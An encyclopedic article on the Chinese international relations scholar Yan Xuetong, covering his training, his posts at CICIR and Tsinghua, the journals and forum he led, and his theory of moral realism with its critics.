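# Yan Xuetong: career, institutions and ideas of a Chinese realist

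## Training in Beijing and Berkeley, and work at a state research institute

Yan Xuetong (阎学通, born 1952) is a Chinese scholar of international relations and the founder of a theory he calls moral realism, which holds that the quality of political leadership is the main cause of great powers' rise and decline. As of November 2025 he was a distinguished professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and honorary president of its international relations institute, according to Peking University's *YAN Xuetong* (2025). Foreign readers turn to him mostly for a view of China's rise from inside the Chinese debate, in terms familiar to Western theorists. A Tsinghua University profile lists translations of his books into seven languages. In *China's Rise and IR Theory*, a University of Pennsylvania podcast from late 2020, Neysun Mahboubi mentions that others have called Yan a "liberal hawk", a label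 Mahboubi finds imperfect. The label reflects Yan's view that China should assert its power more openly but can lead abroad only if it governs fairly at home.

### From Harbin to Berkeley

Most of the dates for Yan's early career come from a CV that Tsinghua University hosts, whose newest entries are from 2010. He was born in Tianjin on 7 December 1952 and received his first degree, in English, from Heilongjiang University in Harbin in January 1982, when he was twenty-nine. That same year he became a research assistant at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state research body in Beijing. In June 1986 he received a master's degree in international politics from Beijing's Institute of International Relations, a teaching university now called the University of International Relations. It is separate from the similarly named institute he later ran at Tsinghua.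 He received a doctorate in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, in May 1992.

Yan began as an Africa specialist, as the English articles listed on his CV show. The first, on the African Development Bank, appeared in December 1985 in *Beijing Review*, a state weekly for foreign readers. The second, from June 1986, was about Sudan's return to civilian rule. In April 1988 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published his "Sino-African Relations in the 1990s" in its *CSIS Africa Notes*. The next article listed, after a five-year gap, is from May 1993 and is about China's security after the Cold War. His early specialization matters for a question about Berkeley that short biographies tend to get slightly wrong.

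### What Waltz taught

Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential international relations theorists of the twentieth century, is the Berkeley scholar most often linked to Yan. Waltz was a realist. Realist theories explain world politics by states pursuing their interests, defined in terms of power, with no authority above them to settle disputes or enforce promises. Earlier realists gave leaders a large role in their explanations. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) was the standard statement of realism for a generation, wrote at length about statesmen's prudence and appetite for power.

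In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz set out structural realism, which explains outcomes by the distribution of power among states and not by who leads them. He argued, roughly, that because no government stands over states, each has to see to its own survival. That need pushes all of them towards the same tasks, such as arming, watching rivals and finding allies, whatever their constitution or creed. States therefore differ mainly in how capable they are of performing these tasks, and international systems differ in how power is distributed among their members. Waltz thought one could derive broad regularities from that distribution, above all that states tend to balance against whoever threatens to dominate, but not the particular decisions of a particular government.

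Waltz was most interested in bipolarity, a distribution of power in which two states are far stronger than all others, as the United States and the Soviet Union were after 1945. He held that a bipolar world is more stable than one with several great powers. When there are several, each has to guess who will side with whom, and a weak ally can drag a strong one into a war, as he thought had happened in 1914. In a bipolar world, each of the two knows that the other is its main threat. Gaining or losing a small ally changes little, so each relies chiefly on building up its own strength.

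The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, five months before Yan received his doctorate. Critics of Waltz pointed out that Mikhail Gorbachev's choices had a lot to do with it, while Waltz's structural theory leaves out individual leaders. Waltz could reply that he had never offered to predict any one state's policy. Still, the criticism is serious, and Yan later departed from Waltz on similar grounds by treating leadership as a cause in its own right.

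### Who supervised the dissertation

Mahboubi describes Yan as trained at Berkeley "under Kenneth Waltz". This could mean only that Yan attended Waltz's classes, and the limited evidence suggests that his supervisor was someone else.

The evidence is a recollection by Tang Shiping, an international relations scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai. In a January 2012 blog post, Tang wrote that he had made a point of looking at Yan's dissertation before returning to China. He remembered it as a comparison of the development policies of Kenya and Zambia, and supposed that Carl Rosberg had supervised it. Tang could easily have obtained a copy, since his CV, Fudan University's *唐世平* (2021), lists a Berkeley master's degree from June 1999. But he was recalling something he had read more than a decade earlier, and he admitted that he had not understood much of it at the time.

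Rosberg does fit. SourceWatch's *Carl G. Rosberg* describes him as an expert in African politics and co-author, with John Nottingham, of *The Myth of Mau Mau: Nationalism in Kenya* (1966), which covers one of Yan's two countries. The dates fit less well, because the reference entry *Rosberg, Carl G(ustaf) 1923–1996* dates the end of his Berkeley professorship to 1989, three years before Yan finished. But retired professors often keep supervising their last students, and SourceWatch gives his later title as professor emeritus.

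Most likely, then, Rosberg supervised Yan's dissertation and Waltz taught him. Yan's CV gives neither the supervisor nor the dissertation's title, but the dissertation's title page would settle both. If Tang remembers the subject correctly, Yan did his doctoral research in comparative politics, the study of politics within countries, and came to international relations theory separately. Tang teases him about the "gorgeous turn" Yan made towards international politics after he returned to Beijing.

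### CICIR and its work

CICIR, where he made that turn, belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Mahboubi calls it the country's premier "government-connected" research institute on international affairs. It is the ministry's eleventh bureau and specialises in work that can be done openly. Its staff read what foreign governments, newspapers and scholars publish, exchange visits with foreign academics, and write assessments for the ministry and the leadership. Some people move between the institute and the rest of the ministry. *The New York Times* reported in December 2023 that Yuan Peng, a specialist on the United States and former president of CICIR, had reappeared under a new name as a vice minister of state security. Yuan's promotion is not evidence that Yan made a similar move, and Yan's CV lists no post in the ministry outside CICIR.

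Yan rose quickly at CICIR after Berkeley. He was an associate research professor in 1992, deputy director of the Department of World Political Studies in 1993, research professor in 1995 and director of the Center for Foreign Policy Studies in 1996. He was also an adjunct professor at Peking University (1993–1996) and at the school where he had earned his master's degree (1993–1999). He returned to the United States several times, going to Berkeley in the summer of 1994, the Georgia Institute of Technology in the spring of 1995, and the Monterey Institute of International Studies in the autumn of 1998.

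Yan's CV omits his internal reports but lists his public writing. Between 1993 and 1997 he published five articles in *Contemporary International Relations*, CICIR's own journal, and between 1994 and 1999 he wrote eighteen opinion pieces for *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper. Their titles reflect the disputes of the decade. "US Fuels Cross-Straits Tension" appeared on 20 March 1996, three days before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, while Chinese forces were holding exercises nearby. "India Tests Destabilize Peace" followed India's nuclear tests in May 1998. In one week of May 1999 he published three pieces in the paper, two of them on American allegations of Chinese theft. He also wrote for the American press. In June 1996 he told readers of *The Washington Post*'s national weekly that China posed no threat to the world, and in September 1999 he told readers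 of *The Asian Wall Street Journal* to take China's warnings of war seriously. Judging by their titles, much of this writing presented the government's case to an audience whose thinking Yan understood.

### How long he was there

The CV contradicts itself about his time at CICIR. Its summary paragraph gives his service as 1982–84 and 1992–2000, about ten years in all, but its list of ranks has him as an assistant research professor there in 1988, during the supposed gap. The World Economic Forum's *Yan Xuetong* gives the same split dates in almost the same words, so it is probably a copy and should not count as independent evidence. Mahboubi writes of "almost 20 years". Chinese biographies give continuous service from September 1982 to June 2000, or seventeen years and nine months. Some online biographies give more than two decades, which no set of dates supports.

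The first two versions can both be right if one counts all the years he was employed and the other only the years he was at work. The gap between them runs from 1984, two years before his master's degree, to his doctorate, so it appears to have been for study. If CICIR kept him on its staff while he studied, he could have been promoted in 1988, and the longer span would be correct as a period of employment. The shorter version probably still omits some time he worked there. He finished his master's degree in June 1986, and unless he left for California almost at once, he must have worked somewhere in between, most likely at CICIR. The evidence best fits his having been on the staff from 1982 to 2000, with long absences for study.

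### The New Security Concept

The largest claim about Yan's years at CICIR is that he helped write Chinese doctrine. From the later 1990s the Chinese government promoted the New Security Concept, which held that states should seek security through dialogue and cooperation rather than through military blocs directed at a third country. Its obvious target was the American alliance system, which had continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

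In an essay written in 2017, the Russian researchers Krivokhizh and Soboleva say that the New Security Concept was based on a new approach to security that Yan and his colleagues at CICIR had developed. They credit Yan in particular with proposing that future military alliances would form against specific threats rather than hostile states. They also trace to the concept the idea, which runs through his later theory, that a China working to solve problems jointly holds a moral advantage over a United States still caught in the bloc mentality of the Cold War.

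This is thin support for so large a claim. Krivokhizh and Soboleva make it in passing, about twenty years after the event, in the introduction to an essay on another subject. Yan's CV, which lists even his seats on journal advisory boards, does not mention the concept. It does show that he was well placed to contribute. He joined a committee on security at the China Asia-Pacific Association in 1995, took over CICIR's foreign policy centre in 1996, and was soon publishing under titles like "Dialogue Mechanism Cuts Misunderstanding" (November 1997) and "Cooperation Key to Regional Peace" (March 1998). These titles use the concept's vocabulary and date from the right years. But he could have published much the same list if he had only been explaining the idea to newspaper readers, and official doctrines do not name their authors. It seems fair to call him a probable contributor, but the evidence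 falls well short of showing that he was the concept's author.

Mahboubi notes that Yan later became known for insisting that China needs alliances of some kind. This is hard to reconcile with a doctrine usually read as a rejection of alliances, but it is more consistent with the specific idea that Krivokhizh and Soboleva attribute to him, which kept alliances but changed their purpose.

### *Analysis of China's National Interests*

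Yan made his name in China with his book *Analysis of China's National Interests*. A publisher in his home city of Tianjin released it in 1996, and it won the China Book Prize in 1998. Its central argument is that China's foreign policy should serve the national interest, not the interests of a class or the cause of proletarian internationalism.

Official Marxism in China had an argument against this idea, though it may seem obvious to a reader brought up on Western diplomacy. Marxism held that the state is an instrument of the ruling class, so what a government calls the national interest is really the interest of whoever rules. It also held that workers in different countries have more in common with one another than with their own employers. A socialist state therefore had a duty to help workers' revolutions elsewhere, even at some sacrifice to itself. This duty, called proletarian internationalism,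 was the official reason for supporting revolutionary movements abroad under Mao.

Yan rejects the first step. If a nation as a whole has interests, such as security or trade, then a policy can be judged by whether it advances them, and a foreign communist party has no special claim on Chinese money. A Marxist could still object that "the nation" conceals winners and losers. Everyone who buys steel pays for a tariff that protects a steelworks, and somebody has to decide whose gain counts as China's. The objection is especially strong in a one-party state, where the party makes that decision.

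But the book was consistent with government policy. Under Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, the government had largely stopped exporting revolution well before anyone wrote a treatise to justify the change. Yan had also prepared for the book with a December 1994 article in CICIR's journal, "Deng Xiaoping's Outlook on State Interest", which linked the idea to Deng, the one person whose name could make it respectable. (The CV translates the idea as "state interest" in 1994 and "national interests" in 1996. Chinese uses one phrase, *guojia liyi*, for both, which makes it easier to move from the interests of a government to those of a people.) The book's systematic treatment of the idea was new. Tang, who also has criticisms, calls the book a landmark in Chinese international relations and doubts that there had been anything like it before.

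The book is also realist, though it owes more to Morgenthau than to Waltz. The national interest was Morgenthau's central concept, whereas Waltz assumed little more than that states want to survive. Having argued that China should pursue its own interests, Yan turned to the obstacles it faced. In 1998 he co-wrote a study of the international environment for China's rise, and in 2000, the year he left CICIR for Tsinghua, he published *American Hegemony and China's Security*.

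## The institute, the journals and the forum at Tsinghua

The institute Yan ran at Tsinghua for more than two decades was founded before he arrived. The university, known mainly for engineering, started a small teaching group for international politics in its department of philosophy and sociology in December 1993. In January 1997 it opened an Institute of International Studies under Xue Mouhong, a former Chinese ambassador to Kenya. According to Tsinghua University's *Introduction to Department of International Relations*, Yan joined as executive director in July 2000 and later became director. His CV lists him as director from 2000, and he probably was in charge from then on.

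Yan has a better claim to have founded the degree programmes and department that grew up around the institute. In 2003 the Ministry of Education let the institute start master's and doctoral programmes, and in 2007 Tsinghua created a Department of International Relations with Yan as its first chair. In October 2010 the university set up an Institute of Modern International Relations with Yan as dean, and by the end of that year Shi Zhiqin had become chair of the department. The 2010 institute seems to be a continuation of the earlier one, since Yan led it before and after the change. On Think Tanks, a directory of policy research bodies, also treats the two as a single body dating from 1997, although Tsinghua describes the 2010 event as a founding, which would make Yan a founding dean.

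The institute specialises in research method, and its project on ancient Chinese political thought fed into Yan's theory. It also had close ties to the state. On Think Tanks mentions its working relationship with government departments, and Tsinghua University's *Introduction* advertises the university department's training for diplomats. Yan continued to advise the government after he left CICIR and the intelligence ministry's payroll. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, lists him as a member of a consultation committee at the Ministry of Commerce, and he was an adjunct professor at the National Defense University, the military's senior academy, from 2003 to 2006.

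### Changes of name and of dean

The institute's English name was Institute of International Studies until 2010, Institute of Modern International Relations until 2015, and Institute for International Relations after that. GRIIS, a research institute in Guangdong, used another variant in its report on the ceremony of 17 November 2010, *Liu Jisen and Tang Xiaosong Participated in the Inaugural Meeting* (2012). It called the new body the "Institute of Contemporary International Relations", which is nearly the same name as CICIR's. An outdated name in a biography suggests an outdated text but doesn't prove it, since Pekingnology, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy debates, was still using the 1997 name in December 2023. "Dean", "director" and "president" are also loose translations, and Tsinghua University calls Yan both honorary dean and honorary president on the same page.

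He became honorary president in 2024, or possibly a little earlier. Peking University listed him as dean on 10 January 2024 and as honorary president on 22 November, while Delphi Economic Forum's *Xuetong Yan* (2024) listed him as dean for a conference in April. The change had happened by 22 November, but it may have come before April, or even before January. Conference organisers often reuse old biographies, and both the January and the April texts also give him a post at the World Peace Forum that he had probably left in 2023.

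Yan's successor is Sun Xuefeng, whom Doha Forum's *Prof. Sun Xuefeng* lists as dean. Sun had worked with Yan for years. He chaired the department from November 2015 to November 2018 and then, according to Tsinghua University, served as the institute's executive deputy dean. He also took over one of Yan's journals.

### Two journals

The institute launched a Chinese-language journal, *Science of International Politics*, in 2005, with Yan as chief editor. Its English title is now *Quarterly Journal of International Politics*. In the journal's guidelines for authors, the editors ask for a clear research question, data analysis and logical inference. They send each manuscript to three specialists and promise a decision within two months. These standards are much like those of an American journal, but they were more of a departure in China, where a good deal of writing on foreign affairs explained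 official policy, as Yan's own *China Daily* pieces had.

The English journal followed on 25 August 2006, when Oxford University Press put the first issue of *The Chinese Journal of International Politics* online. Mukherjee (2006), in *Oxford Journals launch Chinese Journal of International Politics*, described it as a translation of the Chinese journal, which she called the country's first peer-reviewed journal of international studies. That is a publisher's promotional claim and may not be exact. The MacArthur Foundation, an American grant-maker, supported the venture over two years.

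Most foreign scholars of international relations did not read Chinese, so they knew Chinese thinking mostly from official statements and the few scholars who, like Yan, wrote in English. Oxford offered the journal as a remedy, and MacArthur hoped it would bring security specialists in different countries into contact. Tsinghua had the larger ambition of moving Chinese scholarship in the field from the periphery of the profession to its centre.

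The journal soon moved beyond publishing translations. In the *Editor-in-Chief Statement on the Transition to Quarterly Publication* (2010), published when the journal went from two issues a year to four, the editors invited scholars anywhere to submit original work on general theory, China's rise, and ancient and modern Chinese ideas about foreign relations. The change came two years later than Oxford had planned.

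The journal also brought Yan's own ideas to readers abroad. His article in the first issue, "The Rise of China and its Power Status", argued that China had already overtaken Japan, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and India in overall power and would sharply narrow the American lead. MacArthur Foundation's *China Becoming Semi-Superpower* mentions that *The New York Times* covered the argument. Yan published there again in 2008, on the ancient philosopher Xunzi. His articles in the journal he edited are good evidence of his own views, but they are weak evidence that other scholars in his field agree, because referees may hesitate to reject work by the editor who chose them.

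The journal's standing rests on firmer evidence. In 2012 it entered the Social Sciences Citation Index, a commercial index that many universities consult when judging scholars' publications. It is still the only politics journal run from mainland China in the index. Its impact factor, roughly how often scholars cite an average recent article in a year, was 2.344 for 2018. Tsinghua's School of Social Sciences reports that this ranked 15th among 91 international relations journals. For 2022 the figure was 2.0 and the rank 39th of 96, according to 国政学人 (2025), a Chinese digest of new scholarship. It is a respectable journal, though by 2022 it had slipped somewhat from its best years. Well-known outsiders write for it. Dangdai's *La política internacional, según autores de la Universidad de Tsinghua* (2024) lists an article that year by Peter Katzenstein, a prominent American theorist, on whether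 a Chinese school of international relations theory exists.

Yan stepped down as chief editor of the English journal in 2019. Sun became chief editor that year, according to the School of Social Sciences, and had been executive editor since 2006, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Sun Xuefeng*. In the biography accompanying his podcast, recorded in April 2019 and released in November 2020, Mahboubi already calls Yan the journal's senior adviser. It is less clear when Yan stopped editing the Chinese-language journal. His CV of about 2010 lists him as chief editor of both.

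### The World Peace Forum

Tsinghua has held the World Peace Forum, a three-day conference on international security, since 2012. Its partner is the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which is close to the foreign ministry and manages contacts with foreign politicians and scholars. The organisers describe the forum as China's first high-level non-governmental meeting on security. It is non-governmental in that a university sends the invitations, but Tsinghua is a state university and a Chinese vice president regularly gives the opening speech. The chairman in 2015 was Tang Jiaxuan, a former foreign minister (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Li Yuanchao Addresses the Opening Ceremony of the Fourth World Peace Forum*, 2015). The president of Tsinghua now holds that position.

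Most of the prominent foreign guests have left office, such as Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, and Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, who both spoke in 2022. Such guests are useful because they know how governments think and can try out an idea without committing a government to it. Diplomats call such meetings track-two diplomacy. The Asia Foundation's *Asia Foundation Co-Hosts Panel on the Korean Peninsula at World Peace Forum* (2018) describes a panel held a few weeks after Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un first met. A former South Korean foreign minister, a former Japanese deputy foreign minister and a professor from China's National Defense University discussed the obstacles to denuclearisation. The host government also uses the forum to promote its own ideas, as Vice President Han Zheng did in his 2025 speech on a series of Xi Jinping's initiatives.

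For 2025, Tsinghua University's *13th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua* (2025) reports nearly 400 participants at the opening ceremony, while Xinhua's *13th World Peace Forum held in Beijing with focus on global security* (2025) reports more than 1,200 guests from 86 countries and regions, apparently counting everyone who came over the three days. Far fewer people spoke. A week beforehand, the organisers expected a little over 60 foreign speakers, at least 17 of them of ministerial rank or above.

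Yan was secretary-general for more than the forum's first decade. Judging by his and his successor's public activities, the secretary-general draws up the forum's programme, brings in the guests and deals with the press. The East is Read reports in *Yan Xuetong says digital space is even more important than people realize* that in June 2023 Yan introduced that year's forum to journalists, gave them a talk on world politics and took their questions. The secretary-general does not seem to preside over the opening ceremony. Yang Bin, the university's provost, did that in 2022, when Tsinghua University listed Yan among those attending as secretary-general.

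By 26 June 2025, Yan was no longer secretary-general of the World Peace Forum. Yang Bin briefed the press in that role that day and said that Yan had "previously served" in it, according to the transcript in The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong's press briefing ahead of 13th World Peace Forum* (2025). Tsinghua also called Yang secretary-general at the opening in July 2025 and again in July 2026, so Wikipedia was wrong to still have Yan in the post in 2025. The exact end of Yan's term depends on Peking University, which dates it 2012–2023. The two biographies from early 2024, one of them Peking University's own, conflict with this, but they use a stock paragraph in the present tense, which is less reliable than a text that gives the first and last years of the term. It is less clear who ran the 2024 forum, because Tsinghua University's *12th World Peace Forum opens in Beijing* (2024) names a chairman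 but no secretary-general.

Yan still takes part in the forum but does not run it. At the 2025 briefing, Yang explained the programme and the arrangements for reporters, and Yan then lectured on the fighting between Israel and Iran. On 3 July 2026 he moderated the first plenary session, on rebuilding peace in the Middle East, with former foreign ministers of Pakistan, Jordan and Australia. Tsinghua University's *14th World Peace Forum opens at Tsinghua, highlighting global governance* identifies him as the institute's honorary president.

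Yan was also president of the management board of the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, which the Carnegie Endowment and the university ran together in Beijing, until June 2020. Sun's position as a resident scholar there ended in the same month, so Yan's post probably ended because of the centre's own arrangements and not because of anything he had done.

### Methods, facts and a public exam

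Yan has taught research methods for most of his time at Tsinghua. His textbook, *Practical Methods of International Studies*, came out in 2001, and the Ministry of Education approved it for teaching in 2006. The third edition, with Sun as co-author, followed in 2021. The institute also runs a methods workshop, and the university announced in August 2020 that the eighteenth had finished. The approach is roughly the one expected of contributors to the English journal, which is to pose a question, review earlier findings, propose an explanation, and test it against evidence in a way others could repeat. This is standard practice in American political science, where Yan trained.

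In the autumn of 2022 he and his colleagues changed the aim of their teaching from independent analysis to telling true information from false, because they believed that reasoning cannot make up for wrong facts. Yan explained the change in a December 2023 article, which Pekingnology translated. He has students read signed work in professional journals, trace every quotation to a source, and avoid phrases such as "in the near future", which could mean months or years.

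Yan's students also test popular theories against events. One is Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilisations", which has many admirers in China and holds that conflict after the Cold War would run mainly between cultures. The students checked it against wars such as Kosovo in 1999, when mostly Christian NATO countries fought on the side of Muslim Albanians, and Iraq in 2003, when Muslim Gulf states sided with the United States. These cases count against a simple version of the thesis, though a few chosen wars cannot show how common such cases are. A comparison of Trump's unilateral policy towards China with Biden's multilateral one is less convincing. The students found that Biden's had damaged relations more, but relations were already bad when he took office, and comparing two presidents cannot separate the effect of his policy from what he inherited.

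Yan has since taken the same campaign outside the university. On Sunday 5 July 2026, two days after he moderated at the forum, candidates in a Beijing hotel sat the fourth annual International Relations Basic Knowledge Proficiency Test, a 60-minute closed-book exam. Cao (2026), in *Why a Chinese academic wants the public to take a test*, reports Yan's complaint that short videos have made misleading accounts of world affairs much worse. He told her that some subjects at Tsinghua start from zero, but he puts public understanding of foreign affairs at "negative one". Cao adds that Chinese censors leave foreign affairs comparatively free, so video makers can chase traffic there. The exam's weakness is that people willing to spend a Sunday taking it are probably not the viewers Yan is most worried about.

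### Posts since 2000

Several published biographies of Yan are out of date. ChinaFile, an American online magazine, still lists him as dean, secretary-general and editor-in-chief. The Carnegie Endowment describes his board presidency as past but his editorship as current. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has an old page that names him as director and chief editor, and a newer one that gives the honorary title.

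| Post | Dates | Successor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive director, then director or dean, Tsinghua institute | July 2000 to 2024 (probably) | Sun Xuefeng | Tsinghua University; Peking University |
| Chair, Department of International Relations | 2007 to 2010 | Shi Zhiqin | Tsinghua University |
| Chief editor, *Science of International Politics* | From 2005; end date unclear | Unclear | Yan's CV |
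| Chief editor, *The Chinese Journal of International Politics* | 2006 (probably) to 2019 | Sun Xuefeng | School of Social Sciences |
| Secretary-general, World Peace Forum | 2012 to 2023 | Yang Bin, by June 2025 | Peking University; The East is Read |
| President of the management board, Carnegie–Tsinghua Center | Until June 2020 | Unclear | Carnegie Endowment |
| Honorary president, Tsinghua institute | By 22 November 2024; still in July 2026 | None | Peking University; Tsinghua University |

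## Moral realism and its critics

Moral realism is Yan's explanation of how a rising state can overtake a dominant state that is still stronger in most respects, a question his work of the 1990s left open. He has China in mind. Krivokhizh and Soboleva report his view that China would be the first rising state to take a superpower's place while trailing it in technology, economic strength, ideology and political system. Yan thinks leadership can make up the difference, because a well-led state gets more out of its resources and other states are more willing to follow it.

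### The pre-Qin project

In 2005 Yan and colleagues at Tsinghua began reading pre-Qin thought, the Chinese political philosophy from before the unification of 221 BC, in search of concepts for a modern theory. For more than five centuries before unification, many largely independent states fought, allied with and absorbed one another in what is now China. Yan and his colleagues thought that world resembled today's. They studied seven thinkers, including Confucius, Laozi and Xunzi, along with several ancient histories and anthologies.

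Hwang (2021), in *Reappraising the Chinese School of International Relations*, divides the work into three phases. The group published a reader of annotated texts in 2008, then drew theories of interstate politics from individual thinkers, and finally applied the results to historical cases. Yan (2011) summed up the main finding in *The New York Times*, writing that the rival schools of the period all held that influence abroad depends on political power, and that political power depends above all on morally informed leadership.

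Yan drew most heavily on Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, in developing a scheme of three kinds of leading state. A tyranny (*qiang*) relies on force alone. A hegemony (*ba*) relies mostly on its strength but keeps its promises to its allies. A humane authority (*wang*) leads because others accept it as just and true to its word.

The theory took shape over about a decade. *Ancient Chinese Thought, Modern Chinese Power* (2011) contains three of Yan's essays, three commentaries by other Chinese scholars and his response. Feng Zhang, a reviewer of the book, gave the theory its name, as he recalls in *The Conception of Morality in Moral Realism* (2024). Yan set out the theory systematically in a Chinese-language article in 2014 and in an English-language book, *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, in 2019. He and a Tsinghua colleague, Fang Yuanyuan, later edited a volume debating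 it, *The Essence of Interstate Leadership* (2023). Its chapters, including Zhang's, went online in 2024.

### The formula

Yan expresses a state's total strength, which he calls comprehensive state power (CP), in a formula from his work on Xunzi:

CP = (M + E + C) × P

M is military power, E is economic power and C is cultural power. P is political power, which is roughly the leadership's ability to make the other three effective. Yan counts both culture and politics as "soft power", which attracts rather than compels. But he puts culture inside the brackets with military and economic power, as another resource, and leaves politics outside.

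In an invented example, a leading state has 100 units of military, economic and cultural power combined and a P of 0.6, so its comprehensive state power is 100 × 0.6 = 60. A rising state with 75 units and a P of 0.9 scores 75 × 0.9 = 67.5, so it is ahead despite having a quarter fewer resources. It would overtake the leading state at any P above 0.8, because 75 × 0.8 = 60.

Leadership carries weight in the formula because it is a multiplier. Ten more units of military power would add only 6 points to the leading state's score, whereas raising its P from 0.6 to 0.7 would add 10 and put it back in front at 70. If its P fell to zero, it would have no power, however large its army.

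Yan's formula makes leadership decisive only if leadership can change much faster than an economy or a navy, because a 10 per cent rise in P has the same effect as a 10 per cent rise in the whole of M + E + C. Yan and Fang (2024), in *Interstate Leadership, Moral Realism, and their Critics*, point out that Donald Trump's administration started with the same power resources as Barack Obama's. Under the formula, any sudden change in American power at that moment had to come through P.

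Yan also treats political power as relative. In the 2011 book he argued that Obama's election had raised America's political power and correspondingly reduced China's. The formula doesn't capture this, because each state has its own P. It would need an extra rule, for instance that one state's gain in P is always another's loss.

### Types of leadership

Yan sorts national leaders by what they want abroad and how they pursue it. An inactive leader has no foreign ambitions and avoids conflict even when doing so sacrifices the country's strategic goals. A conservative leader wants to preserve the status quo and relies on trade to ease tensions. A proactive leader tries to raise the country's standing by political means, such as alliances. An aggressive leader usually turns to force. Yan recommends proactive leadership to a rising state because it changes the state's position without a war and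 is the easiest to combine with moral conduct.

In Yan's account, a state's power determines which interests it can reasonably pursue, and its type of leadership determines its strategy, so two states in similar positions can behave quite differently. The types are not always easy to apply. Krivokhizh and Soboleva noted in 2017 that Yan considers Vladimir Putin a proactive leader. Others might call him aggressive because Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

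A second set of types describes how a great power leads other states. Hwang explains that in the 2019 book Yan sorts powers by whether they are trustworthy and whether they apply the same standard to everyone or a double standard, treating allies well and rivals badly. This produces a fourth type, "anemocracy".

| Type of international leadership | Trustworthy? | One standard for allies and rivals? |
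|---|---|---|
| Humane authority | Yes | Yes |
| Hegemony | Yes | No |
| Tyranny | No | Yes |
| Anemocracy | No | No |

Yan classifies the European great powers before the Second World War as tyrannies, and the United States and the Soviet Union after it as hegemonies. This leaves humane authority without a modern example, so its supposed advantages rest largely on ancient texts and reasoning.

A hegemony spreads norms by persuading or pressing other states to adopt the rules it favours. A humane authority, in Yan's view, follows the rules itself, and others copy it because they can see that doing so works. He expects this order to be the most stable, presumably because states that have chosen a rule need less policing. But a small state may admire a great power's restraint and still break a rule when a neighbour threatens it.

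### What China should do

Yan's best-known advice is that China should give up its policy of non-alignment and form alliances. A state that makes no commitments has few chances to show that it keeps its word. If China took on obligations to allies and made sacrifices to meet them, it would gain what Yan calls strategic reliability. Other governments would trust it more, which would raise its political power and, under the formula, its total strength.

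Yan's work with Fang gives a reason for caution about alliances. They describe a dilemma in which a rising state that bids for leadership provokes the dominant power and its clients, yet cannot offer the world as much as the dominant power does. Alliances are a rather visible bid for leadership. Yan answers that fear of a rising state will grow anyway, so China is better off facing it with allies. That is plausible, but an alliance can also create the fear it was meant to offset, and the theory gives no way to predict which effect will be larger.

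Yan found early support for a bolder policy in China's record after 2012. In *From Keeping a Low Profile to Striving for Achievement* (2014), he argued that China's relations with other countries had improved over two years of more assertive diplomacy, contrary to many scholars' predictions. Such a short period can show at most that assertiveness had not yet backfired.

Yan wants China to hold itself to higher standards as it grows. He argues that strong states should carry heavier duties, as rich countries did on emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, while weaker ones accept some unequal rules, such as the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. He also wants China to open its borders to travel and labour migration, and to avoid the American habit of urging one political system on everyone. China Books Review's *Follow the leader* objects to his view of equality. Yan argues that equal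 rights that ignore differences in strength leave the weak at the mercy of the strong, while supporters of democracy see equal rights as the protection the weak most need.

This programme puts reform at home first, because humane authority requires a government to act by the same values at home and abroad. Yan writes that leaders long in power "often become more impulsive, less risk aware", which a reviewer in China Books Review reads as a veiled warning about Xi Jinping's removal of presidential term limits in 2018. Yan names no one, but he probably expected readers to make the connection when he published the sentence in 2019.

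### Objections and replies

Krivokhizh and Soboleva complain that Yan never clearly defines political power and only compares it to ancient notions such as virtue, benevolence and justice. Yan does name some signs of it, such as a government's willingness and ability to carry out reforms and a country's attraction for talented immigrants. His 2019 types of leadership add trustworthiness and consistency. A researcher could observe all of these, but none of them gives a value for P, and a small difference in P can change which state is ahead. In the invented example, a P of 0.75 would give the rising state a score of 56.25, leaving it behind the dominant state.

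The theory also risks circularity, because anyone who knows that a state rose can conclude afterwards that its leaders must have been good. To avoid this, researchers would have to rate leaders before the outcome is known, using rules that would give the same answer when others applied them. Telò (2024), in *Innovation of Moral Realism and Dialogue with It*, likewise holds that the theory still needs evidence of how well it suits research on the current global transition.

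Other critics doubt that a realist can treat morality as a cause, especially one who claims to practise science. Yan replies that they have misread realism. Morgenthau denied that any one nation's morals were the moral law of the universe, but he did not deny that morality matters in politics. Yan adds that by morality he means universal standards, not American or Chinese ones. Some of these are permanent, such as honouring alliance treaties and paying debts. Others change over time. Hereditary rule was once normal, but people now expect elections.

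This answers fairly well the charge that morality and realism are incompatible. It is less successful in showing that the theory is scientific because, as Krivokhizh and Soboleva point out, Yan doesn't explain who decides what counts as moral in a given age. He could say that he measures only what other governments believe to be moral, which surveys and diplomatic records might show. Political power would then be close to reputation, which is a respectable scientific variable but less than virtue.

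Zhang, by contrast, thinks moral realism contains too little morality. Yan judges a government's morality by how well its policies serve the nation's interests and capabilities, which leaves out justice and care. Zhang also argues that Yan misses two senses of morality in Xunzi, as duty and as virtue. Yan would accept part of this criticism, since Hwang reports that Yan openly treats morality as a means for a state to pursue its interests and win support. But this works only if others trust the state. An ally that believes China keeps promises only when doing so benefits China will not rely on it in a crisis, when keeping them would be a burden. Yan therefore seems to need leaders who value their word for more than its usefulness, but a purely instrumental theory gives leaders no reason to do so.

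Historians and philosophers also object to Yan's use of ancient sources, because scholars are unsure when some of the texts were written and how closely they match real events, and because ancient kingdoms were not modern states. Yan answers that he is trying to explain the present, not study the past. He adds that the distance between past and present is one of time, not of East and West, so the concepts can still be universal. This is a good defence of borrowing ideas from the texts, but it does not justify using the texts as evidence that moral rulers win.

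Critics also accuse Yan of ignoring the parts of the texts that do not suit him. One of his seven thinkers, Han Fei, is famous for advising rulers to trust law and punishment over virtue. The period ended when the state of Qin conquered all its rivals. Yan could reply that the Qin dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, and that he claims an advantage for moral leadership only over the long term. That reply depends heavily on how long the term is, since almost any conqueror loses eventually.

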